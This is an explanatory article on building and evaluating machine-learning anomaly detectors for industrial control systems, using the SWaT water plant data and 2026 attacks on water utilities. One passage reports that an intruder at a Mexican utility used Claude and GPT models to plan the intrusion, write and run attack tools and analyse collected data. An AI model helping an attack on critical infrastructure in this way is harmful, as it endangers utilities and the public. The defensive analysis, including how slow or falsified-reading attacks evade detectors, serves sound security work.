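# Machine learning for anomaly detection in critical infrastructure: building it, testing it and deciding how far to trust it

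## What a learned anomaly detector does in a plant, and who relies on it

Anomaly detection means looking for measurements that do not fit an established pattern. In critical infrastructure, these are measurements of physical equipment, such as the water level in a tank or the voltage on a power line. A learned anomaly detector is software that builds a model of normal operation from a plant's past records and raises an alarm when new readings depart from that model. It works alongside the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. An attacker who gets into OT or a worn-out valve can overflow a tank or wreck a pump, so operators have reason to want early warning of both.

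Much of the published evidence on these detectors comes from test plants. Few utilities run the detectors. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* to find out why AI-based detection is still uncommon.

### The example plant

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore whose recorded data are a standard test set for detectors. iTrust, a cyber-security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built it. The plant opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres of water a minute, according to iTrust's page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. *SWaT* (2016) lists the plant's purposes, which include studying how attacks affect a treatment system and how well detection works during an attack.

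The water passes through six stages. Each has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors.

1. A motorised valve admits raw water to a tank. A level sensor, LIT-101, measures the depth, and pump P-101 sends the water on.
2. Analysers measure the chemistry of the water, including its acidity and conductivity, and the PLC adjusts the pumps that dose it with chemicals.
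3. The water collects in a second tank and passes through ultrafiltration membranes, which hold back particles larger than 0.1 micrometres, bacteria included.
4. From a third tank it flows past ultraviolet lamps. These remove free chlorine, which would damage the membranes of the next stage.
5. Reverse osmosis takes out dissolved impurities and splits the flow into a clean stream and a reject stream.
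6. Two tanks store the two streams, and the plant uses the reject water to wash the ultrafiltration membranes.

The stages depend on one another. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a pump in stage 3 whose operation depends on the tank level in stage 4, and a pressure sensor that triggers an alarm and a backwash when the ultrafiltration membranes clog. So a reading can look normal by itself but be wrong given what the neighbouring equipment is doing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, therefore modelled SWaT's sensors and actuators (the pumps, valves and other devices that act on the water) together instead of one at a time.

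### One reading, from the tank to the detector

LIT-101 converts the water level in the first tank into an electronic value, which a ring-shaped network on the plant floor carries to the stage 1 PLC. The PLC runs a program that repeatedly reads the latest sensor values, computes what the valve and pumps should do, and sends them commands. A second network connects all six PLCs to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, through which operators see and command the plant. Operators see the level there as a number on a screen and can override the PLC. The historian, the database of the plant's past readings, records the value once a second.

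The detector comes last in this chain and reads the historian's records or a live copy of the same data. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) describes how SWaT, like many industrial sites, divides its network into zones for the plant floor, the control room and the enterprise, so the detector's position on the network affects what it can access. The detector's supplier often cannot see the PLC's program. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they worked with classify PLC code as confidential and will not share it even with contracted security vendors. Operators are usually willing to let a vendor passively collect the PLC's inputs and outputs, so the detector has to work with those.

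The readings that plant operators see can be false. In intrusions at US water, energy and government sites in 2026, attackers altered the data on operators' displays, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar attack staged on SWaT, in which the researchers raised the reported level of the stage 3 tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The PLC responded to the apparent surplus by running a pump, and the real level fell below its low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

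A detector that takes its data from the historian also receives the false 1,100 mm value. It has to find the attack indirectly, for example from a sudden jump in the reported level or from a level that does not match the flows in and out of the tank.

### The recorded data

Goh and colleagues ran SWaT continuously for 11 days in December 2015 and January 2016. It operated normally for the first seven days, and they launched 36 attacks over the remaining four. The resulting dataset has 946,722 rows, one per second, each with the values of 51 devices (25 sensors and 26 actuators). Some columns carry no information because one pump was not yet in service and another was not used during the collection.

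The researchers carried out the attacks in these experiments themselves. They assumed that an intruder had already reached the plant's network, then intercepted data packets and changed the values inside. Twenty-six of the attacks targeted a single device, four targeted several devices in one stage, and the other six spanned stages. Goh and colleagues give durations of a few minutes to an hour, but *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) puts the longest attack at nine hours.

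iTrust's data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives a different total of 41 attacks. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) explain that the totals differ because five of the numbered attacks had no effect on the physical state of the plant and so left no trace in the log. SWaT is still in regular use despite its weaknesses as a test, and *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) includes it among five public benchmarks.

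### Anomalies, faults and attacks

An anomaly is behaviour that the plant does not show in normal operation. A fault is an unintended failure of equipment or software. An attack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plant, over a network or by interfering with a physical part. Faults and attacks can both produce anomalies, and Inoue and colleagues also mention operator errors and misconfigured software as causes.

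The records from Singapore contain an example of each:

- **A fault.** During a long recording in December 2023, a flow sensor at WADI, SWaT's sister plant for water distribution, was defective. Staff set the flow at that point to zero to avoid triggering it. Nobody had attacked it.
- **An attack.** Goh and colleagues shut off pump P-101 and held the reported level of the first tank at 700 mm for 12 minutes, aiming to make the tank overflow. All the equipment was sound, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.
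- **Neither.** The first version of the 2015 recording began while staff were draining a storage tank for 30 minutes. The level changed although there was no ordinary flow in or out. iTrust describes this as maintenance outside normal operations, and later issued a version without the half hour.

An attack need not be an anomaly either, at least in the readings, as the five attacks without physical effect demonstrate.

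Readings alone are often not enough to tell what caused an anomaly. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, compare pressure data from a leak caused by an attacker with data from a similar leak caused by a fault, and find that a statistical detector could not distinguish them. Of the 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers they interviewed, 18 had no measure in place for distinguishing attacks from faults and had not come across a reasonably robust one. An alarm from a learned detector means that the plant is behaving differently from its recorded past behaviour, and someone still has to investigate the cause.

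### Learning what is normal

Training a model to recognise attacks from examples is difficult because most plants have few recorded attacks or none. By contrast, a plant that logs once a second adds 86,400 rows of mostly normal operation to its historian every day. Li and colleagues point out that methods that learn from labelled examples need enough normal and anomalous ones, and anomalies are typically rare. Labelling is also difficult, since Goh and colleagues argue that in a real plant one can at best assume which stretches of the record contain a fault or an attack. Even at SWaT, where researchers may attack the plant whenever they like, normal data are far easier to obtain. iTrust's later releases include clean recordings of 136 and 105 hours, while one session in July 2019 set aside a single hour for six attacks.

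A list of known attacks would also leave out the ones nobody has tried yet. Most designers therefore use normal-only training, which fits the detector to records of normal operation without examples of attacks. The trained detector gives each new reading or stretch of readings an anomaly score, which is higher the less the data resemble normal operation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

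Inoue and colleagues' neural network shows one way to compute a score. From the log so far, it estimates how probable each possible next entry is. The score is

score = −log q(current entry | earlier entries),

where q is the probability the network assigns. A pump position that the network rates at one in two adds about 0.7 to the score. One that it rates at one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Other detectors score the residual, the difference between a measured value and the value the model expected: if the model predicts a tank level of 520 mm and the sensor reports 700 mm, the residual is 180 mm. Neither calculation fixes the threshold. Inoue and colleagues thought it difficult to derive one from theory and chose theirs by experiment.

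A detector trained only on normal data treats anything missing from that data as suspicious, including legitimate operation. For example, SWaT's pump P-102 is a standby that runs when the main pump fails. Abdelaty and colleagues observe that it stayed in one state throughout the training data, then took a second, equally normal state during the test period. A detector trained without examples of the second state is liable to raise a false alarm when it occurs.

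### Counting hits and misses

Four measures describe a detector's performance, and all of them come from one table of counts. The figures below are invented and cover one day of readings, one per second, including a 20-minute attack.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Normal readings | 852 | 84,348 | 85,200 |
| Total | 1,752 | 84,648 | 86,400 |

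- *Recall* is the share of attack readings that the detector flags: 900 / 1,200 = 0.75.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged readings that are attacks: 900 / 1,752 = 0.51.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.51 × 0.75 / (0.51 + 0.75) = 0.61. It is high only when both are high.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of normal readings that the detector flags: 852 / 85,200 = 0.01.

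Almost half the flagged readings in the table are false alarms, even with a false positive rate of 1%, because normal readings outnumber attack readings by 71 to one.

On the SWaT data, Inoue and colleagues' neural network reached a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.80. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.70. The support vector machine flagged about 0.8% of attack-free windows (short runs of consecutive readings). With a new window every second, that would be nearly 700 false alarms a day.

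Recall over readings can also be misleading, because a long attack contributes many more readings than a short one. The neural network caught about two-thirds of the attack readings, but Inoue and colleagues also list its recall for each attack, and it is zero for 23 of the 36.

### Who relies on the output

Operators use the detector most directly. They see the alarm, check it against their screens and decide what to do. The practitioners Fung and colleagues interviewed also coordinate the response and analyse past data to improve their alarm rules. Many struggle to diagnose an anomaly after it is detected. Maintenance staff take over when the cause looks like a fault. In the plants Ahmed and colleagues describe, a central team repairs or replaces parts, often while the process keeps running. If the alarm points to an attack, the plant may shut down for hours, and managers answer for the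 cost.

Some alarms trigger an action without human involvement. The clogging alarm in SWaT automatically starts a backwash, and a plant could connect a learned detector to its equipment in the same way. A false alarm would then operate equipment directly. The public never sees the alarms but depends on the result because, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, OT controls physical systems that can harm people.

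All these people rely on the detector both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert comes, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none. False alarms reduce compliance. Three of the industrial staff quoted in *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) had come to ignore e-mails about potential anomalies after too many false ones.

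Misses are harder to notice, because a missed attack and a quiet day look the same from the control room. Recall and the number of separate attacks caught are better guides to whether operators can rely on the absence of an alarm than the share of unflagged readings that are normal. In the invented table, that share is 99.6%, but attacks are so rare that it would be 98.6% on the same day for a detector that never raised an alarm.

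People can trust a detector too much or too little. Fung and colleagues found that low trust in vendors' technology was among the barriers to adoption, and some of the distrusted products may work. An operator may also trust a poor detector because it has been quiet for a year. A detector is trustworthy for a particular use when the evidence justifies relying on it for that use. Official definitions of trustworthy AI are broader, but this one is enough to show that the same detector can be trustworthy for one use and not for another. Inoue and colleagues' results give an operator at SWaT some reason to investigate when their neural network raises an alarm, although its precision would fall in a plant where attacks are rarer than in a four-day experiment. But the network missed 23 of 36 attacks, so the results give the operator no good reason to treat a lack of alarms as a sign that the plant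 is safe.

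## Deciding whether to use one, and what it should watch

Whether a plant should have a learned detector depends partly on how attackers are likely to get in and what they would do once inside. Two recent campaigns against water utilities give evidence on both. One disrupted dozens of US utilities in July 2026. In the other, an intruder at a Mexican utility used commercial AI models to look for a way into the control equipment, but failed.

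### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

Attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. The FBI and EPA's notice of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), describes their method. The attackers found PLCs they could reach over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords. The utilities could then no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped working. By the date of the notice, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.

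Some of the attacks had physical effects. The FBI and EPA list loss of pressure and flooding, and warn that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The city of Braham lost its well and treatment plant until operators restored service, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Most of the affected utilities kept running under manual control, and local officials said the water stayed safe. Utilities issue boil-water notices as a precaution, so the notices are consistent with what the officials said.

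Later counts are higher but less certain. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the total at no fewer than 12 states and 100 municipalities. A separate CSIS tally by Musheno (2026), *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, draws on press reports and CSIS's own analysis. Its figures, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota. A count based on press reports will miss incidents that nobody publicised.

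The US government has not publicly confirmed who was responsible. The FBI and EPA notice names no country or group. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August, citing two unnamed people, that intelligence agencies were confident Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign but had not formally attributed it. President Trump said he did not think Iran was the culprit. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guard Corps, claimed responsibility, but CSIS cautions that Iranian groups publicise attacks for effect and sometimes exaggerate them. In December, Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* still described Iranian involvement as suspected.

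### What a detector could have seen in July

In every attack, an intruder connected to an exposed PLC and changed its settings, and the utility then lost contact with the PLC, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026).

A network monitor could have flagged the connection itself, because it came from an address that had not communicated with the controller before. But the monitor would have needed a sensor on that link, and the utility may not have known the link existed. CISA warns that the targets include cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors, and that these may be missing from the utility's records and from routine scans. Neither official document gives the time between the first connection and the lockout, so it is unclear how much warning an alarm would have given.

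Device logs, or a regular comparison of each controller's settings with a saved copy, could have shown the next step, the change of address and password. Staff at one organisation noticed discrepancies in the ladder logic (the program a PLC runs) at several sites and reported that the organisation's project files had changed. An operator can find such a change by comparing the files with a reference copy, without machine learning.

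Process readings would probably have looked normal until they stopped arriving. A rule that raises an alarm after a minute without data would catch that as well as a neural network could. Falling pressure or flooding would come later, and a model could only detect either from sensors that were still reporting.

Process readings would have been more useful in an earlier campaign, described in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies. The agencies last updated it on 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, so it is not evidence of who carried those out. It covers intrusions since at least March at water, energy and government sites. At one victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the PLC's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe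 operating conditions. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned.

A detector on a separate computer keeps running when an attacker disables the alarms inside a PLC, and it could still notice the plant behaving oddly as long as it receives true readings. The same is true of a simple high-level alarm on a separate computer.

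Network traffic may be less revealing in a campaign of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that the group's servers ran legitimate engineering software, so their traffic resembled an engineer's normal session. A detector that checks only the commands might miss it. The source address would still be unfamiliar, so a firewall that accepts only known addresses would block the connection even if the commands were normal.

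### The attempted intrusion at Monterrey

Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, reports that an intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, then tried to reach its OT. Dragos examined 350 artefacts, most of them AI-generated scripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run tools, and OpenAI's GPT models mainly to analyse the data collected. OpenAI confirmed that the intruder had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries, and said it had banned the accounts. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

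As far as Dragos could tell, the intruder had not set out to attack OT. Claude analyzed the office network and identified a SCADA and industrial gateway platform as a potentially critical target. The intruder then tried default and known passwords on it, without success. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found no evidence that operational systems were compromised.

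A detector that watched only the physical process would have detected nothing, because nothing happened to the water. The useful signs were on the network and in the logs: unusual activity on office computers, new connections towards the gateway, and a run of failed logins. These came before any physical effect, when staff could still have cut the connection.

Dragos's researchers saw no new techniques against industrial equipment, but they concluded that the AI models sped up the use of publicly known methods and could shorten the time between a break-in on the office network and an attempted attack on the plant. If that is right, an alert that nobody reads until the next working day loses much of its value. Dragos has a commercial interest in advising operators to monitor traffic inside OT networks, but its recommendations to separate networks and strengthen authentication don't depend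 on buying a monitoring product.

### Choosing what to watch

The table compares three kinds of data. Its last two columns are inferences from the published accounts of the incidents.

| Data | What it can reveal | What it can miss | First sign in July 2026 | First sign at Monterrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | New connections, unfamiliar addresses, unusual commands | Equipment faults, traffic on links with no sensor, intruders who behave like engineers | Connection to the PLC from outside | New connections towards the gateway |
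| Process readings | Physical effects of attacks and faults, readings that contradict each other | Everything before the physical effect, false readings that agree with each other | Readings stop | None |
| Device logs and settings | Failed logins, changed passwords and addresses, altered programs | Worn equipment, readings falsified in transit, devices that keep no log | Change of address and password | Failed logins |

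Combining sources should therefore help, and *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* tested this on SWaT. The study used a recording of 3 hours 45 minutes that included staged attacks. It condensed millions of network packets into one-second summaries to match the process data, which left about 13,500 rows. It trained several kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks, on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. It tried each model on network data alone, process data alone and both together.

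Recall improved with the combined data. The weakest single source was the log of the industrial protocol that the PLCs use, probably because it was noisy. The paper presents recall as histograms across models, so it gives no single figure for the gain. The models also learned from labelled attacks, whereas most plants would have to use detectors trained only on normal data. This is some evidence that the two sources complement each other, but it does not show how well a combined detector would find an attack it had never seen.

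The paper's other measure, weighted precision, barely reflects false alarms. It averages the precision for attack readings and for normal readings, weighted by class size. For the invented day in the previous section, it is 0.99, even though almost half the flagged readings were false alarms. A buyer should ask for the precision on attacks alone.

Preparing the data also removed clues that would matter in a real intrusion. The researchers left out source and destination addresses because the most frequent address in any second is not very informative, although they acknowledge that a single malicious address would be a much stronger sign of attack. They also interpolated missing data where they could. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a utility that did the same could hide a loss of contact, the main symptom of the July attacks.

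### Simpler measures first

The federal advice after July was mostly about keeping attackers out. CISA told utilities to disconnect PLCs from the internet, route remote access through a gateway, change default passwords, and accept connections only from known machines. The FBI and EPA also recommended leaving a PLC's key switch in the "run" position, which blocks unauthorised changes to its program.

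These measures address the weaknesses that the attackers used, which CSIS lists as default passwords, OT connected to the internet and missing authentication. Removing the internet connection would have kept the attackers away from the PLC, whereas a detector could at best have alerted the utility to their presence. Disconnection also produces no false alarms for staff to investigate.

Many plants have yet to disconnect their controllers from the internet. Securin, a security vendor, found 791 controllers of one of the attacked models still reachable online on 17 November, almost four months after the attacks, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Some of these may not belong to water utilities. Another security company, Forescout, found that seven in ten exposed units were on mobile networks. A utility therefore has to find and list its modems before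 it can disconnect them or decide where to put a detector's sensors.

There are few independent figures on how many operators monitor their OT networks at all. The 18 interviews in the previous section explain reluctance to adopt AI but cannot give a rate. The nearest official figure, which covers basic defences, comes from EPA inspections between September 2023 and May 2024. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* reports that more than 70% of the water systems inspected broke basic federal rules on cybersecurity. The EPA's examples included unchanged default passwords and logins that still worked for former employees. Inspected systems may not be typical, and some will have improved since, but the figure suggests that many utilities have more basic problems to fix before they buy a learned detector.

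Two simple forms of detection are also worth setting up before a learned model. One is a fixed limit, which raises an alarm when a reading passes a set value, such as the highest safe level of a tank. It is easy to understand and test, but it misses false readings that stay within the limit. In the SWaT attack that held the reported level of the first tank at 700 mm while the attackers tried to make it overflow, any limit above 700 mm would have failed to raise an alarm.

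A process invariant is a relation between readings that must hold because of physics or plant design. For example, if more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise. In the 700 mm attack, water was still coming in and the outgoing pump was off, so a level reading that did not move should have broken this rule. But an engineer who knows the plant usually has to choose the invariants (the next section covers how software computes them), and an attacker can satisfy them by falsifying the level and flow readings consistently.

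### What a learned detector can add

The main argument for machine learning is that nobody can write down every relation in a plant. SWaT has 51 recorded devices, which makes 1,275 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or delays between stages. A model can learn relations that no engineer thought to list, so it might notice an attack that nobody anticipated. It may also catch misuse by someone with legitimate access, such as a contractor, whom passwords and firewalls won't stop.

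The other reason is that a detector can catch slow faults earlier than a fixed limit. Suppose a pump wears out and delivers two percentage points less of its normal flow each month, and a fixed limit raises an alarm below 80%. The flow reaches that limit after ten months. A detector that predicts the flow from the pump's speed and the pressure, and raises an alarm when the measured flow differs from the prediction by more than 5%, would react in the third month. This advantage disappears if normal variation is larger than 5%, or if someone retrains the model on data from the worn pump, because its predictions will then match the lower flow. An engineer could write this check by hand, but a learned model is more useful where there are hundreds of such relations.

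Both arguments are plausible, but evidence from working plants is thin, and the test results so far justify only modest expectations. The SWaT neural network missed 23 of 36 attacks of kinds it had never seen, and detecting such attacks is the task that justifies buying a learned detector. Staff also have to investigate the alarms. Hammer notes that most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the US are small and have no IT department. A crew of two could not handle the support vector machine's nearly 700 false alarms a day.

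A small utility with a few remote pumping stations will usually gain more from disconnecting its PLCs, setting alarms for lost contact and changed settings, and adding limits and invariants for its main tanks. A learned detector makes more sense at a larger plant that has already done this, keeps a good archive of readings and has staff to follow up alarms. Such a plant could begin by monitoring process readings from the equipment where a slow fault or an altered program would do the most harm, along with network connections at the boundary between office and plant. It should take the readings from as close to the sensors as it safely can, because an attacker who alters the data behind the operators' displays may otherwise alter the detector's data too.

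## How the main detectors work

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues divide a detector into a model that predicts the next reading and a statistical test on the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The model can be one line of arithmetic or a large neural network. Some methods make no prediction and instead measure how far a reading lies from past ones.

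### A tank and a cumulative sum

The simplest model is a process invariant. Take a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, an inflow of 2 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1. The extra cubic metre spreads over 2 square metres, so the level should rise by half a metre an hour, or 8.33 mm a minute. In general,

expected level = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area.

The mass balance uses readings from a level sensor and two flow meters. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) applies it to the first tank at SWaT, but starts from the commands to the inlet valve and the pump. If the valve is open and the pump is on, the plant's design determines how much the level should change.

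Now suppose the level sensor sticks at 500 mm. Every minute the model expects 508.33 mm and the sensor reports 500 mm, so the residual r is 8.33 mm in size. A test that compares each residual with a 20 mm limit will never raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds the residuals up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary noise, and S starts at zero. With k = 3 mm and an alarm threshold of 20 mm, S passes the threshold in the fourth minute.

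| Minute | Size of residual (mm) | S (mm) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 | 5.33 | No |
| 2 | 8.33 | 10.67 | No |
| 3 | 8.33 | 16.00 | No |
| 4 | 8.33 | 21.33 | Yes |

By then the real level has risen by 33 mm. Urbina and colleagues set k above the average residual in normal operation, so that S does not keep growing, and reset S to zero after each alarm. With a smaller k, the detector would find the stuck sensor sooner but raise more false alarms.

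The method misses errors smaller than k. If an attacker makes the reported level rise 2.9 mm a minute too slowly, S stays at zero (ignoring noise) while the reported level falls another 174 mm behind the true level every hour. Like any invariant check, the method also misses false readings that are consistent with each other.

Urbina and colleagues tried slow attacks on a six-stage water treatment testbed, assuming an attacker who knew the model and the threshold. The tank would overflow if the real water level rose 0.3 m above the reported level. When the detector tested each residual separately, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and those caused many false alarms. When it used a cumulative sum, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented an overflow. The researchers consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single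 tank.

The calculation takes a few additions per reading, so almost any computer can run it. Finding the invariants is more expensive. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), SWaT had one mass-balance rule for each tank, plus rules that applied only in a particular state of the plant, for example that a certain flow meter must then read above zero. Engineers derived the second group from the plant's design. (Power grids check measurements against physical laws across a whole network, under the name state estimation.)

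Software can do part of this work. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) lists techniques, such as linear regression and association rule mining, that extract invariants from a plant's past records. Association rule mining looks for conditions that regularly occur together. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract candidate relations, then keeps those that the recorded data support. For SWaT, these include flow balances and links between pressure and flow.

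Zhou and colleagues use symbolic regression to search for a formula that reproduces a PLC's outputs from its inputs. An alarm can then include the formula that the PLC violated, which helps investigators. But the method assumes the sensor readings are true. In the attack that raised a reported tank level to 1,100 mm, the PLC responded correctly to a false reading, so a check of its logic would have found nothing wrong.

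Mined invariants still miss many attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which the invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 SWaT attacks. The other attacks affected places without sensors or changed readings by less than the normal noise.

### Learned ranges and principal component analysis

The most basic learned detector records the lowest and highest value of each sensor in the training data and flags anything outside that range. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured an F1 of 0.231 for it on SWaT, barely above the 0.218 for random guessing. Like a fixed limit, it misses false readings within the range, and it raises false alarms when normal operation changes. In SWaT, for example, Abdelaty and colleagues report that a conductivity sensor read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data but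 between 168 and 267 in the test period.

Principal component analysis (PCA) learns how sensors vary together. For example, two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree, so their readings lie along a line when plotted against each other. Readings of 2.0 on one meter and 1.0 on the other may each be unremarkable, but together they give a point 0.71 from the line, and this distance is the anomaly score.

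With 51 devices, the line becomes a flat surface with more dimensions, known as a subspace. PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most and measures how far each new reading lies from the subspace they form:

score = ‖(x − m) − UUᵀ(x − m)‖

Here x is the row of readings, m is the average row in the training data, and the columns of U are the chosen directions. The double bars stand for the size of the remaining error. Sarfraz and colleagues keep 30 directions for SWaT and use the largest error on any single device as the score.

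PCA detects readings that are inconsistent with each other, but it misses unusual values that keep their usual proportions. For example, if both flow meters report 3.0 when neither has ever exceeded 2.0, the point is still on the line and scores zero. Li and colleagues add that PCA works only for highly correlated data and assumes that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution.

Basic PCA also checks each moment separately. A tank level of 500 mm is ordinary, so the detector needs a window of consecutive readings to detect that the level is stuck there. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that PCA with a sliding window reached a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.879 on SWaT. The survey attributes this to the linear relations between many of the plant's sensors and actuators. PCA may perform worse on a plant where these relations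 are less linear.

For 51 devices and 30 directions, each score takes about 3,000 multiplications.

### Isolation forests, boundaries and neighbours

The next four methods treat each row of readings as a point and measure how unusual its position is. Like basic PCA, they will miss the stuck level sensor unless the input also includes recent changes or a window of readings.

**Isolation forest.** The software takes a random sample of the training rows, picks a sensor at random, cuts the sample in two at a random value and repeats this on each part. An unusual row ends up alone after a few cuts, and an ordinary one takes more. A forest of many such trees gives the score

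score = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the new reading and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 rows, c is about 10.2. A reading that four cuts isolate scores 0.76, and one that needs ten scores 0.51. The method is good at finding extreme values. It is weaker on readings that are wrong only in relation to each other, like the two flow meters, because each cut considers one sensor. A hundred trees need roughly a thousand comparisons per reading.

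**One-class support vector machine.** To draw its boundary around the normal data, this method selects some training rows near the edge, called support vectors, and gives each a weight αᵢ. The score is

score = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where xᵢ is a support vector, γ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance, and ρ sets the boundary. A positive score means that the reading is outside. The boundary can be curved, so the method can learn relations that PCA cannot, but a poor choice of γ makes it too loose or too tight. The cost grows with the training data. If the designer allows 1% of the training rows to fall outside the boundary, at least 1% become support vectors. For a week of one-second records, that is more than 6,000 rows to compare with every new reading.

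**Nearest neighbour.** Training involves little more than storing the normal records. The score for a new reading is its distance from the closest stored record. The detector catches combinations of values that the plant has never produced but misses attacks that imitate a recorded state. A direct search through a week of SWaT data would compare each new reading with 604,800 rows of 51 values. Indexing the records or storing a smaller sample reduces the work.

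**Local density.** Plain distance has a problem when the plant is steadier in some modes than in others. Suppose a level varies by 1 mm when the plant is idle and by 20 mm during a backwash. A reading 5 mm from its neighbours is odd in the first mode and ordinary in the second. The local outlier factor corrects for this:

score = average density around the reading's neighbours / density around the reading.

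A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the reading lies in an unusually sparse region of the data. The method may still flag readings from a legitimate operating mode if the training data contain only a few examples of it.

Fitting times can differ by hours. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) ran three of these methods on SWaT's network traffic. On its most demanding representation of the data, the isolation forest took about 45 minutes to fit, the one-class support vector machine nearly 20 hours, and the local outlier factor just over 40 hours.

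Published accuracy is a less reliable guide, because the set-up of a test can matter almost as much as the method. *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) collects SWaT results from several papers, including an F1 of 0.88 for a double isolation forest and 0.35 for a nearest-neighbour method. But Sarfraz and colleagues measured 0.78 for nearest-neighbour distance on data from the same plant.

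### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It trains on normal data, so it should rebuild normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

score = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

where E compresses the readings and D rebuilds them. The input can be a single row or a window of rows.

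If E and D are linear, this is PCA in another form, as Sarfraz and colleagues point out. A non-linear autoencoder can also learn curved relations, such as the one between a pump's pressure and its flow. But a network with too much capacity can reconstruct attack readings as well as normal ones, so the error stays low during an attack.

Results on SWaT vary widely. The 2021 survey reports that an autoencoder scored close to sliding-window PCA when given the frequencies in a window of readings. Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) compared five neural network designs on six datasets in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*. The best on SWaT was an autoencoder with convolutional layers, which look for short patterns in the data, but its F1 was only 0.509. On three of the other datasets, which consist mainly of network traffic, the best models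 scored nearly 1.000. Gümüş and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on how easily normal and attack data separate.

Li and colleagues built a more elaborate relative of the autoencoder from two networks. A generator learns to produce realistic stretches of readings, while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The score is a weighted sum of two parts:

score = λ × (reconstruction residual) + (1 − λ) × (discriminator output).

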